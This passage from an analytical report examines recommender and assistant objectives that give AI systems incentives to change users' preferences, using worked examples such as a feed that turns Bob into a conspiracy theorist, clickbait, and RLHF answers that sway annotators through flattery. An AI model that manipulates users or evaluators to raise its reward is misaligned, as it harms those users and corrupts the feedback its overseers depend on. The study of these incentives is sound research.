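The AI system's policy chooses the action a, while designers and institutions determine m. In Bob's feed, the choice of the next video would be part of a, and an autoplay setting would be part of m (own example). The distinction helps show whether Bob changed because of what the algorithm learned or because of how people designed the product.

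*Constructive Alignment* then limits how a system may change a person while it pursues an estimate of their well-being. One limit, on inner coherence, caps the discounted sum of how much the person's layers of preference disagree about what to do at each step. This sum depends only on the trajectory, so a designer could add the same limit to a DR-MDP (own inference).

Another limit is that the person, as they are at the end, should not strongly prefer a readily available alternative to what happened. If the feed shows Bob conspiracy content at every step, influenced Bob gives that run the highest possible score, so he doesn't prefer any alternative. By itself, this limit would allow the system to turn him into a conspiracy theorist (own inference). The paper also calls for preference change to be epistemically grounded and bounded against manipulation, and those conditions would have to prevent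 this outcome.

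## Incentives to change the user, and the planning horizon

A rule against manipulating people requires a way to tell whether a system has changed someone. Bob might have found the conspiracy videos without the feed, so Carroll and colleagues compare every policy with an inaction policy, π_noop, under which the system does nothing at any step.

### Influence compared with doing nothing

Under the inaction policy, each possible sequence of evaluators has some probability. These probabilities are the natural reward evolution:

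$$P(\theta_0,\theta_1,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})$$

A policy influences the reward if it makes reward sequences more or less likely than they would be under natural evolution. An objective creates an influence incentive if all of its optimal policies influence the reward, so there is no incentive if even one of them leaves natural evolution unchanged.

Bob starts in the natural state and would stay there if the system left him alone, so a feed that turns him into a conspiracy theorist influences him. If he is already influenced, inaction would return him to the natural state at the next step, so a feed that keeps showing him videos also influences him, although he never changes. If nothing could return him to that state, the same feed would not influence him by this definition (own inference).

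The definition covers influence that is only a by-product, as well as deliberate influence. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, the objective rewards only the randomness of the system's behaviour. The best policy for Bob's feed would then choose at random at each step, and would often turn him into a conspiracy theorist without gaining anything from it. In the causal diagrams of Everitt and colleagues, the system would have no incentive to influence Bob, because no path runs through him to the reward. Carroll and colleagues chose the broader definition because side effects can harm people too, but it also counts harmless changes, such as a feed getting Bob interested in gardening.

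The formula omits the last action's effect on the person, because the sequence ends with the evaluator present at the last step (own observation). Taken literally, the definition implies that no one-step policy could influence anybody, yet the paper discusses one-step influence at length. Adding θ_H, the person's condition after the last step, fixes this.

Defining inaction is harder. In their news feed example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction because a feed ranked by users' votes would probably show it, though they admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. Researchers who measure the effects of social media have compared recommenders with a feed in order of posting, random recommendations, other recommenders and no platform at all. The choice of baseline can determine whether a recommender appears to influence users. If Bob's friends post conspiracy videos every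 day, a recommender that shows him the same videos has no influence compared with a feed in order of posting, but a great deal compared with no platform (own example).

### Scoring each step by the person present

Several earlier calculations scored each step as Bob would at that moment. This rule is the real-time objective:

$$U_{\text{RT}}(\xi)=R_{\theta_0}(s_0,a_0,s_1)+R_{\theta_1}(s_1,a_1,s_2)+\dots+R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1},a_{H-1},s_H)$$

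The argument for scoring each step by the user's preferences at that step is that the user at that step is the one who experiences it. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come close to doing this, because their reward is usually a click or some other sign of engagement from the user at that step.

The table compares the two policies for a Bob who starts as natural (own arithmetic).

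| Steps | Always leave Bob alone | Always show him the content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | −100 + 100 = 0 |
| 3 | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Over H steps, leaving Bob alone earns 10H and showing him the content earns 100H − 200, so the two would break even at about 2.2 steps. No mixture of the two actions earns more than the better of these totals. The real-time objective therefore creates an incentive to influence him only at horizons of three steps or more. An appendix table in Carroll and colleagues' paper lists influence as optimal for Bob at every horizon, which contradicts both their main text and these totals.

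A discount factor can replace the fixed number of steps. If the feed runs forever, showing the content is better when the discount factor is above 0.55 (own arithmetic). At 0.55, the discounted steps add up to 1/(1 − 0.55), or about 2.2, which is the same break-even point as before.

In the real-time objective, the policy determines how much each Bob counts, so the designer has no weights to set. If the feed always leaves Bob alone for ten steps, natural Bob evaluates all ten. If it always shows him the content, natural Bob evaluates one step and influenced Bob evaluates nine. If a designer instead fixed these shares as weights for every step, as in a multi-objective model, each policy would be better under the weights it produces. With 10% for natural Bob and 90% for influenced Bob, showing the content scores 80 points a step and leaving him alone scores −89. With 100% for natural Bob, leaving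 him alone scores 10 and showing the content scores −100 (own arithmetic).

The total of 800 therefore comes mostly from influenced Bob's approval of the videos, while the total of 100 comes from natural Bob's approval of being left alone. Natural Bob's objection to the videos takes 100 points off the feed's total only once, however long the videos continue, because after the first step Bob is influenced and approves of them.

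### A theorem about long horizons

Carroll and colleagues prove that Bob's case belongs to a wider class. Their theorem covers decision processes with the following features:

- There are finitely many states and no randomness.
- There are two possible evaluators, and the person starts as one of them.
- The person changes only if the system takes a particular action in a particular state, which it is able to reach.
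- The change is permanent.

Let g₀ be the highest average real-time reward per step that the system can earn over an infinite horizon without changing the person. Let g₁ be the average that some policy can earn after changing the person. If g₁ is greater than g₀, the real-time objective creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon.

The proof constructs a policy that changes the person as soon as possible and then follows the policy that earns g₁. The first few steps may score very badly, but that loss is fixed, and each later step gains about g₁ − g₀ over policies that leave the person unchanged. Beyond some horizon, the constructed policy therefore beats any given policy of that kind.

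A single horizon has to work against every policy that leaves the person unchanged. The published proof takes the longest of the individual horizons, on the grounds that there are finitely many policies. That is true of policies that ignore the date, but an optimal policy may depend on how many steps remain. The theorem still holds (own derivation). Any run that leaves the person unchanged can be split into loops through the states, none of which averages more than g₀, plus a leftover stretch of bounded length. Its total can therefore exceed g₀H only by a fixed amount, and the influencing policy's gains outweigh that amount once H is large enough.

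The theorem does not strictly cover Bob, because he recovers when the feed stops influencing him. If his change were permanent, the theorem would apply with g₀ = 10 and g₁ = 100. It would also apply to a child who finds piano lessons tedious for a year and then loves playing (own example), so an influence incentive does not prove manipulation. The theorem gives no figure for how long the horizon has to be, which a designer would need to know to stay below the threshold.

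### What a longer horizon changes

Earlier research gave conflicting advice about planning horizons. Krueger and colleagues proposed myopic systems to keep incentives for influence hidden, while others showed that one-step systems could have such incentives too. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. A system cannot learn a form of influence that takes 50 steps if its training runs last for 20. A longer horizon can also make influence worthwhile, because there is more time to make up for the reward lost in changing the user. Suppose it takes 50 videos to change Bob, and natural Bob scores each one at −100. At a horizon of 50 steps or fewer, influenced Bob never scores a video. At 51 to 111 steps, he scores some, but too few to make up for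 the loss. From 112 steps onwards, showing the 50 videos is the better policy (own arithmetic).

Third, a system with a longer horizon can account for delayed losses. In the paper's clickbait example, a misleading headline gets a better immediate response than ordinary news, but the reader then loses trust in the recommendations and responds less to everything. A system that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait, while one with a longer horizon counts the later drop in responses and chooses the news.

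These effects can oppose each other for the same user. Suppose Bob's feed can also show him clickbait, which natural Bob scores at 15. After seeing it, he permanently distrusts the feed and gives 2 to being left alone and less to everything else. Influenced Bob still gives 100 to conspiracy content and −100 to anything else. With these invented numbers, the best total for each first action is as follows (own arithmetic).

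| Steps the feed plans ahead | Leave alone first | Clickbait first | Conspiracy content first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | −100 |
| 2 | 25 | 17 | 0 |
| 3 | 35 | 19 | 100 |

A feed that plans one step ahead shows Bob clickbait. With a two-step horizon it leaves him alone, and with a three-step horizon it turns him into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues similarly warn that a recommender with a horizon long enough to avoid clickbait may also be able to discover how to addict its users.

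The 25 in the table assumes that the feed leaves Bob alone until the last step, when lost trust no longer matters, and then shows him clickbait. This happens if the horizon is the length of the run. If the horizon is instead how far ahead the feed plans, and the feed replans at every step, it never reaches the last step of a plan and always leaves Bob alone. A social media feed has no natural end, so the horizon is usually better understood as planning depth (own inference).

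There are also cases where influencing the user is optimal only at intermediate horizons. In an example from the paper's appendix, doing nothing earns a reward of 1 per step. Changing the user takes two steps with a reward of −10 each, after which the reward starts at 9 and falls by 1 each step.

| Horizon | Total with influence | Total without |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −20 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 |
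| 15 | 19 | 15 |
| 16 | 15 | 16 |

Influence is optimal from six steps to fifteen. A designer who tested the system at five steps and at twenty would find nothing wrong.

In another constructed case, the best policy changes with every step added to the horizon. Influencing the person gives a reward of 1 at every step. Not influencing them gives a tiny reward at the first step, then alternates between 2 and 0. Influence is therefore optimal only when the horizon is odd. Both paths average 1 per step in the long run, so the theorem does not apply. Carroll and colleagues regard such cases as contrived and expect the best policy to change only a few times in real settings. They conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every influence incentive.

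### Judging at the end, or one step at a time

The final-reward objective lets the person as they are after the last step score the whole run:

$$U_{\text{FR}}(\xi)=R_{\theta_H}(s_0,a_0,s_1)+R_{\theta_H}(s_1,a_1,s_2)+\dots+R_{\theta_H}(s_{H-1},a_{H-1},s_H)$$

It is attractive because people often judge better in hindsight. For Bob, though, it leaves out natural Bob's −100, which was the only restraint on the real-time objective. Showing him one video makes him influenced, and influenced Bob scores that video at 100, while natural Bob scores being left alone at 10. Influence is therefore optimal even at a horizon of one step (own arithmetic).

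Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings. An annotator reads two answers to the end and picks the better one. If each word counts as a step, an answer can influence the annotator before they judge it, so flattery, a confident tone or a convenient omission can all make it more likely to be picked. Carroll and colleagues concede that this stretches the idea of preference change, and they assume that annotators return to the same starting condition before each answer. The influence also falls on the annotator, who may not be one of the chatbot's eventual users.

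The myopic objective maximises only the current step's score, as given by the user at that step. A myopic feed leaves natural Bob alone, keeps influenced Bob influenced and shows clickbait to anyone who would click on it. RLHF also resembles this objective if a whole answer counts as one step, because training usually rewards only the next answer and ignores the rest of the conversation. RLHF can therefore fall under either objective, depending on what the analyst calls a step.

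#### How retraining lengthens the horizon

A system that chooses one step at a time may also be less myopic than it looks. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube's recommender in 2016 chose each video by predicting its effect on the watch time of the whole session. It planned only the next video, but the session's watch time also depends on what the system recommends afterwards, so its predictions depend on its own later behaviour.

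Suppose Bob's feed works this way, but with three-step sessions and Bob's real-time scores in place of watch time. It predicts the session total for each possible next step, picks the one with the higher total, and retrains on the resulting sessions. At first, it always leaves Bob alone. Its predictions are accurate even for choices it seldom makes (own arithmetic).

| Version of the feed | Predicted total if the session opens with a video for natural Bob | Predicted total if it opens by leaving him alone |
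|---|---|---|
| 1. Always leaves Bob alone | −100 − 100 + 10 = −190 | 30 |
| 2. Shows videos only to influenced Bob | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 |
| 3. Also opens sessions with natural Bob by showing a video | 100 | 30 |

Under version 1, showing natural Bob a video is a mistake, because the feed would then leave influenced Bob alone and he would hate that. In the same data, influenced Bob wants videos, so version 2 shows them to him. An opening video now leads to two more that he likes, so version 3 opens with one. Further retraining does not change the policy. Version 3 is the best policy for the real-time objective over three steps, although no version planned a sequence.

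The procedure amounts to policy iteration. If the predictions are accurate enough, it arrives at the same policy as reinforcement learning with the longer horizon. Carroll and colleagues had found no published proof of this, though they write that some people who build recommenders know it informally. They advise treating the longest horizon in a system's metrics as its effective horizon.

The effect may be weaker in real recommenders. The results of choices the system rarely makes are hard to predict well, users also change for reasons unrelated to the system, and many systems filter and reorder their suggestions to add variety. When the paper appeared, nobody had measured how much these factors weaken the effect.

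### A change that every evaluator rejects

In Bob's case the two evaluators disagree, so any policy must go against one of them. The real-time objective can also recommend influence that both evaluators oppose, as an earlier variation on Bob's scores showed. The version in Carroll and colleagues shows why more clearly. The starting evaluator scores inaction at 5 and the influencing action at 0, while the influenced evaluator scores them at 25 and 20. As with Bob, the influencing action leaves the person influenced, and inaction returns them to the starting condition. The table gives the totals over three steps (own arithmetic).

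| Plan | Real-time total | Total by the starting evaluator | Total by the influenced evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing three times | 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 | 15 | 75 |
| Influence twice, then do nothing | 0 + 20 + 25 = 45 | 5 | 65 |

Each evaluator scores inaction 10 points above influence, but the real-time objective scores influence 30 points above inaction. As in the earlier variation, this happens because the influenced evaluator scores everything higher, here by 20 points. If we subtract 20 from all the influenced evaluator's scores, neither evaluator's ranking of the plans changes, but influence now totals 5 and inaction 15. Under fixed weights, the same subtraction lowers every plan equally, so the best plan stays the same (own arithmetic). The real-time objective therefore depends on how generously each evaluator scores overall, which doesn't indicate which action that evaluator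 prefers.

Carroll and colleagues think the system should respect the preference for inaction if every version of the person shares it. One objection is that this preference may be a mistake, because if 25 and 5 measure how good the person feels, the system has made them much happier. Carroll and colleagues answer that a person who valued becoming happier in this way could already have given the influencing action a high score. This answer relies on the scores expressing what each evaluator wants, all things considered. It is weaker if the scores are clicks or momentary ratings, since nobody asked the person about the change as a whole (own inference).

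#### The case for the real-time objective

A determined defender can also dispute the verdict on Bob. If the scores in his table are correct, the videos bring him 800 points over ten steps instead of 100, which the defender would call the better outcome, however much we dislike conspiracy theories.

Carroll and colleagues reply that the conclusion depends on two contested assumptions. The first is that a person's well-being over time is the sum of their well-being at each moment. Philosophers such as James Griffin have criticised this, and others argue that the story of a life matters in its own right, so the same moments may be worth more in one order than in another. The second is that a point means the same to natural Bob as to influenced Bob. Carroll and colleagues still use the first assumption, since all eight of their objectives add up scores, but they take no position on the second.

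Even if both assumptions hold, the scores must be accurate enough to compare, and strategic voting by the two Bobs would distort them.

This reply shows that the numbers alone do not establish the real-time objective, but it doesn't refute the objective. Diana's table is the same as Bob's, so over three steps or more her trainer should nudge her off the couch under this objective, and many people would agree with that. Our unease about Bob may come partly from facts missing from his scores, such as whether the videos are true (own inference). The case where both evaluators object is stronger evidence against the objective, because anyone defending it there has to overrule the person at every stage of their life.

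### Which older models can state these effects

A model needs to express three results: the system can have an incentive to change the person, its actions can select who judges it, and it can exert influence that every evaluator objects to. The table shows to what extent each family of models can do this with its usual definitions (own derivation).

| Model | Incentive to change the evaluator | Final evaluator chosen by the system | Influence that all evaluators reject |
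|---|---|---|---|
| Non-stationary | No | No | No |
| Multi-objective or constrained | No | No | Only the evaluators' ranking |
| Time-inconsistent | No | No | Only for selves that act in turn |
| Earlier models in which actions change the reward | Yes | In part | Only the real-time total |

In a non-stationary MDP with exogenous change, every policy leads to the same sequence of evaluators as inaction, so no policy can influence the reward function. The same is true of Strotz's consumer, whose preferences change only with the passage of time. Multi-objective and constrained models do not record which evaluator is present.

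The earlier models with changeable rewards can represent the incentive to change the user and everything in this section about horizons. For example, Becker and Murphy's heavy drinker did best by drinking every day when the horizon was three days, but by quitting at once when it was ten, because the longer horizon includes later harm that the shorter one leaves out. An ordinary MDP with θ in the state is enough to represent this. Read this way, the theorem is about investment: a sufficiently patient agent will make a permanent move if it leads to better average rewards. Modeling clickbait requires only a state variable for the reader's trust.

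Performative reinforcement learning is similar to the final-reward objective, except that the final-reward objective also uses influenced Bob's reward function to score the steps before he was influenced.

To describe unanimous objection, a model needs both the evaluators' totals and the real-time totals. A multi-objective model contains the evaluators' totals, (15, 75) for inaction and (5, 65) for influence, which show that inaction Pareto-dominates but not why a system would choose influence. Becker's model, or an ordinary MDP with θ in the state, contains the real-time totals, 15 for inaction and 45 for influence, but not the scores that evaluators would give to steps when they were absent. The time-inconsistent procrastinator is a similar case, since each self puts off a chore that all of them would rather do now than twelve days later. But this happens because several selves act one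 after another, whereas here a single system pursues a single objective.

The objection holds even when the system cannot change the person. Suppose an assistant books one of two weekend plans for somebody whose tastes differ between Saturday and Sunday, whatever the assistant does. The Saturday self and the Sunday self each score both days of each plan (own arithmetic).

| Plan | Saturday self's scores | Sunday self's scores | Each day scored by the self present |
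|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 + 3 = 4 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| B | 3 + 0 = 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 3 + 3 = 6 |

Both selves prefer plan A, but plan B scores higher on the real-time objective. A non-stationary model can compute the 2 and the 6, but it omits the scores each self gives to the other's day, and those scores make plan A the unanimous choice. In this example, plan B is easier to defend because it pleases the person on both days and nobody has manipulated them.

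## Objectives meant to limit influence

A system that follows the real-time objective can raise its total reward by changing the person who gives the scores. Carroll and colleagues compare five objectives meant to prevent this. Initial reward, privileged reward and natural-shifts reward fix the evaluators in advance, so the system can't replace them. Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD, a unanimity test, compare each policy with inaction.

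### The first self as judge

The initial-reward objective lets the person as they are at the start score the whole run:

$$U_{\text{IR}}(\xi)=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

The system gains nothing by making Bob a more generous judge, because the scores depend on θ₀, which is fixed before the run begins. Carroll and colleagues think a common training method comes close to this objective. In that method, developers first learn a model of what a user wants and then train a system to maximise it over long interactions. In their example, the user of a therapy chatbot endorses unhealthy thought patterns when the developers learn his reward function. The chatbot then encourages those patterns, even if he would later have come to question them.

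If Bob starts in his natural state, a system with this objective leaves him alone. If he starts influenced, he scores each video at 100 and each step without one at −100, so the system always shows videos. If some outside event then returns him to his natural state, he scores a video at −100. But the system still uses the scores from his influenced state, so it shows him one and makes him influenced again.

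Reward lock-in occurs when a system keeps a person in one evaluator state. Carroll and colleagues adapt the term from debates about whether advanced AI could freeze a whole society's values. Relearning the reward function from time to time may not help, since Bob, once influenced, will ask for videos every time.

In Bob's case, lock-in is a side effect. The system would show the videos even if they had no effect on him, because influenced Bob scores them at 100 whoever is watching (own inference). In a thought experiment based on the cooking game Overcooked, the system locks a person in because it benefits from doing so. A person and a robot earn 25 points for each finished dish. The person also gets θ points for each onion they deliver to a pot and 1 − θ for each plate. Doing a task makes them like it more, so delivering an onion moves θ halfway to 1, and delivering a plate halves it.

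Suppose the person starts at θ = 0, caring only about plates. After one onion θ is 0.5, and after two it is 0.75 (own arithmetic). A person who has begun to like onions will deliver fewer plates, which lowers the total as scored by the starting evaluator. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the robot has a reason to stop the person from delivering an onion, even when the onion would help the team. Under the real-time objective, the robot would instead block the plates, because each dish needs three onions but only one plate.

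### The reluctant poet

An AI that maximizes a person's initial reward can also push them away from their initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will dislike it and score it at −10 per step.

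The other numbers are invented. Ambitious Derek gives a score of 10 to each step he spends as a poet, and both Dereks give 0 to any other step. Encouragement makes him an unhappy poet at the next step. If the assistant leaves him alone, he gives up poetry and becomes ambitious again. The table gives the totals over four steps (own arithmetic).

| Assistant's policy | Ambitious Derek's total | Unhappy Derek's total | Each step scored by the Derek present |
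|---|---|---|---|
| Never encourage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always encourage | 30 | −30 | −30 |
| Encourage only when he is ambitious | 20 | −20 | −20 |

Derek starts out ambitious, so the initial-reward objective recommends constant encouragement. The encouragement turns him into someone who wants the assistant to stop, but the assistant continues. The recommendation would be the same if unhappy Derek scored the encouragement −1,000 instead of −10. Carroll and colleagues conclude that optimizing initial reward can lead to arbitrarily bad outcomes, judged by the scores people give at the time.

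In the last row, the assistant replans at every step and scores the future with Derek's present reward function. This is essentially the TI-ignoring agent of Everitt and colleagues. It encourages Derek until he becomes a poet, lets him give up, and then encourages him again. Replanning therefore spares him some misery, but he never settles into either life.

### A judge picked by the designer

The privileged-reward objective uses one reward function, θ*, that the designer believes to be the right one:

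$$U_{\text{PR}}(\xi)=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta^*}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

Initial reward is the special case in which θ* is θ₀. The motive for using θ* is that people seem to judge better in some states than in others. Evans and colleagues were looking for preferences from a better state when they inferred that a diner preferred the café despite his visits to the donut store. Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (2004) is a more ambitious version, in which AI would act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

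This objective works well if the designer chooses well, but it doesn't guide that choice. It also doesn't remove influence, since privileging ambitious Derek still results in an unhappy poet.

Designers can also privilege an evaluator by accident. If they collect feedback from people in different conditions and don't record the conditions, the model learns a fixed mixture of the judgments in that feedback. Carroll and colleagues treat this mixture as a privileged evaluator who may correspond to no possible person. If half of the feedback about Bob's feed came from his natural state and half from his influenced state, showing him a video would average a reward of 0 and leaving him alone would average −45 (this report's arithmetic), so the system would always show him videos.

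### The person Bob would have become

A fixed judge leaves no room for people to grow. The natural-shifts objective therefore scores each step by the evaluators who would probably have been present at that step if the system had done nothing:

$$U_{\text{NS}}(\xi)=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\sum_{\theta}P(\theta_t=\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})\,R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

If Alice would have lost interest in fast food by the spring anyway, the objective scores the assistant's actions in the spring by the preferences she would have after losing interest. The probabilities of her possible preferences depend on the date and not on the assistant's actions, so they work like the weights of a linear scalarisation that change over time on a known schedule. The objective therefore turns the problem into a non-stationary MDP (own derivation).

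Those weights do not depend on what has actually happened to the person. Suppose that, without the system, friends would turn 40% of people like Bob into conspiracy theorists by a certain date. On that date a video scores −100 × 0.6 + 100 × 0.4 = −20, and leaving the person alone scores 10 × 0.6 − 100 × 0.4 = −34. The system therefore shows everyone the video, including the 60% whom no friend has persuaded. It does so whenever friends would have persuaded more than about 35.5% of people, which matches the earlier finding that natural Bob needs a weight of at least 0.645 to keep the videos off (own arithmetic).

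If Bob starts influenced, inaction would make him natural at the next step. Influenced Bob therefore judges only the first step, and the best plan is to show him one video and then leave him alone. But if the system replans after each video, it predicts Bob's natural evolution from his still-influenced state and again plans one last video. It keeps showing him videos and he never recovers, for much the same reason that the procrastinator never starts work (own derivation).

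Derek's ambition would last if the assistant did nothing, so under this objective, too, the assistant should encourage him. Carroll and colleagues add that this objective keeps the assistant from helping people change for the better faster than they would alone.

### Forbidding any change in the person

Constrained real-time reward keeps the real-time objective, U_RT, but allows only policies that leave the natural reward evolution unchanged:

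$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[U_{\text{RT}}(\xi)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi)=P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})$$

Carroll and colleagues propose optimizing the real-time objective under a constraint that the system not influence people. That objective seems reasonable under the constraint because the system cannot gain by influencing anyone. But the constraint makes the system so cautious that, in most of their examples, the best policy that satisfies it is to do nothing. A tutor or therapist under this rule would have to leave people as they would have been anyway.

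This is a constrained MDP of an unusual kind (own derivation). Put the whole history h in the state, as in the reduction theorem, and let x(h, a) be the probability that a run reaches h and the system then takes action a. For each possible sequence of evaluators θ̄, the constraint is

$$\sum_{h\in L(\bar\theta)}\sum_a x(h,a)=P(\bar\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})$$

Here L(θ̄) is the set of histories that run up to the last decision and contain exactly the sequence θ̄. Every term on the left is a visit frequency and the right-hand side is a fixed number, so the linear programme for constrained MDPs applies. It differs from the earlier examples in three ways:

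- There is one equation for each sequence instead of a few limits. Over ten steps, a Bob who starts natural has 512 possible sequences.
- The designer doesn't choose the numbers on the right, which come from running the inaction policy.
- Some policy always satisfies the constraints, because inaction does.

When natural evolution involves no chance, the equations forbid any action that could make Bob influenced. He would stay natural if left alone, so every sequence in which he becomes influenced must have a probability of zero. When chance is involved, the equations limit averages, and they have the same weakness as other limits on averages. Suppose a friend messages half of all users like Bob, and without the system the message would turn each reader into a lasting conspiracy theorist. A system could hide the message from that half and show conspiracy videos to the other half, which would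 reverse the outcome for every user (own example). Half of the users would still become conspiracy theorists, so the system would satisfy the constraint and, because influence is defined by the same probabilities, would count as having influenced nobody.

A designer who finds the rule too strict could let the probabilities differ by a small total amount, and the problem would still be linear. But a limit on the total would not distinguish a small change in many people from a large change in a few.

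### A veto for every evaluator

Carroll and colleagues also propose an objective that permits influence if nobody objects. A policy is unambiguously desirable if every reachable evaluator likes it at least as much as inaction:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]\qquad\text{for every }\theta\in\Theta$$

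ParetoUD picks a policy that passes this test and that no other passing policy Pareto-dominates. The idea behind the test comes from game theory, where a deal is individually rational if no participant would be better off outside it. The test never adds one evaluator's points to another's, so a point doesn't have to mean the same to natural Bob as to influenced Bob.

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an AI system can persuade Taylor to do either. While stuck, Taylor likes both careers equally, but would come to prefer whichever one the system chose. All three versions of Taylor rank staying stuck last, so both careers pass the test and the system may choose either. Carroll and colleagues leave open whether there is a fairer way to choose than breaking the tie arbitrarily.

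An ordinary Pareto front has no reference point. Over three steps, all four of Bob's pairs of totals were on the front, from (30, −300) with no videos to (−300, 300) with three. Compared with inaction, only (30, −300) passes, because each video lowers natural Bob's total by 110 points. If the baseline were a feed that showed one conspiracy video in three steps, only policies that also showed one on average would pass (own arithmetic). For Bob, the only policies that pass are those that match whatever the designer has called inaction. A better policy can pass only if the baseline is below the front, as it is for Taylor.

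The test also gives a veto to versions of a person who would exist only if the system created them. Suppose Bob's feed can offer gardening videos (own example). Natural Bob prefers them to being left alone, and so does the keen gardener he would become. Influenced Bob, the person conspiracy videos would turn him into, would rather be left alone. The gardening videos pass if the feed has no conspiracy videos, because influenced Bob is then unreachable. If conspiracy videos are added, he becomes reachable and his veto blocks the gardening videos. Adding a harmful option that the system never uses can therefore stop it from doing something harmless.

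### What the five objectives recommend

The table gives the best actions that Carroll and colleagues report for four of their examples. When policies tie, they list the one that looks worst. Bob starts in his natural state unless the table gives another starting state. Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks one. The assistant can make him anxious about dehydration so that he aims for three or four, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for.

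| Objective | Bob's feed | Derek the poet | News reader | Charlie's water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Leave alone; if he starts influenced, always show | Encourage | Clickbait | Raise his target to 3 |
| Privileged reward | Leave alone if natural Bob judges; always show if influenced Bob does | Encourage if ambitious Derek judges; leave alone if unhappy Derek does | Clickbait if the trusting reader judges; news if the disillusioned one does | Raise his target to 3 if the original Charlie judges; to 4 if an anxious one does |
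| Natural-shifts reward | Leave alone | Encourage | Clickbait | Raise his target to 3 |
| Constrained real-time reward | Leave alone | Leave alone | News | Do nothing |
| ParetoUD | Leave alone | Leave alone | News | Raise his target to 3 |

The three objectives that fix the evaluators in advance all allow clickbait. The trusting reader scores a misleading headline above ordinary news, and these objectives keep using those scores after the actual reader has lost trust. The same objectives protect natural Bob only because he dislikes the videos themselves.

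Charlie is the only person in the table for whom ParetoUD recommends influence, and the result is doubtful. Once he aims for three units of water he drinks two, which the original Charlie scores at 0 instead of −1 but the anxious Charlie scores at −5. The anxious Charlie still approves of the policy, presumably because his anxiety lowers his score for every amount of water and two units remain better than one (own inference). The unanimity test only compares options within each evaluator's scores, so it doesn't detect that the change has made everything feel worse. The real-time objective compares score levels across evaluators and does not recommend influencing Charlie. But comparing levels also led it to recommend influence against the wishes of every evaluator when the influenced one gave higher scores to everything.

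### What inaction means

Natural-shifts reward, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD all need a definition of doing nothing. Researchers have used several such baselines for recommenders, and Bob's case shows that the choice of baseline can determine the answer. Carroll and colleagues assume that one of the system's actions amounts to doing nothing, and advise more caution about influence wherever it is hard to say which action that is.

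Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, model the agent's absence with a separate set of transition probabilities, P_∅, which apply when nobody deploys the agent. The run under P_∅ starts from the state of the world when the agent becomes available, and people continue to act in it. The value of this run is the baseline value, and they call an agent that achieves less detrimental.

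One example shows why an idle agent can differ from no agent. The state is a position on a 48 by 48 grid, with rewards highest near one square and lowest near another. Without the agent, human activity moves the state one step closer to the best square 80% of the time. With the agent, the agent's actions determine the moves, and it can choose to stay put. The baseline value, with no agent, is about 7.8. About 4.1 of this comes from the favourable starting position and 3.7 from later human activity. An agent that always stayed put would earn only the 4.1 (own inference). If that idle agent were the baseline, an agent that earned 6 would look helpful, although people would have done better without it.

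Having an idle system can also affect people differently from having no system. If Bob relies on an assistant to choose what he watches and it suggests nothing, he has nothing to do that evening, but without an assistant he might have called a friend (own example). Carroll and colleagues justify their unanimity test as a comparison with the system not existing, and P_∅ fits that justification better than an idle action does.

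When the baseline is the idle policy, both objectives always have a solution, because the idle policy itself satisfies the constraint on θ and passes the unanimity test (own derivation). If the baseline is a world without the system, there may be no policy that meets these conditions, because merely having the feed may change Bob. The designer could take this as a reason not to deploy the system.

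Marklund and colleagues assume that the designer's preferences are fixed, so applying their model to Bob would require P_∅ to cover changes in θ as well. Also, if an earlier version of the feed has already made Bob a lasting conspiracy theorist, a baseline that starts today treats that as his natural state (own inference).

### The same numbers with opposite verdicts

All five objectives must treat Bob and Diana the same, because their scores and transitions are identical. They all leave tired Diana on the couch unless the designer gives priority to her energised self. This limit led Carroll and colleagues to conclude that one cannot identify the right objective from scores and transitions alone.

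This identification argument assumes that natural Bob and energised Diana are the right judges. Someone who thinks the trainer should respect tired Diana's wishes can accept leaving both of them alone. Carroll and colleagues mark nudging Diana as hard to assess and leaving her alone as more or less acceptable. But the conclusion needs only one pair of cases with the same numbers and opposite answers. A child who hates reading lessons until she can read would be a better example than Diana, since few people would treat her early scores as decisive (own example).

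One objection is that the model must be incomplete, and that better measurement would reveal different scores for Bob and Diana. Carroll and colleagues accept that the argument relies partly on incompleteness, but doubt that designers could measure everything relevant. The scores also don't have to be exactly equal for the argument to hold. If they differed by a point or two, a rule could separate Bob from Diana only by relying on a difference unrelated to why conspiracy theories are worse than exercise (own inference).

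Multi-objective models have the same gap, since two problems with identical reward vectors can call for different weights. In those models, the designer can ask the user for the weights, but Bob's answer depends on which reward function he has when asked (own inference).

### Pettigrew's weighted selves

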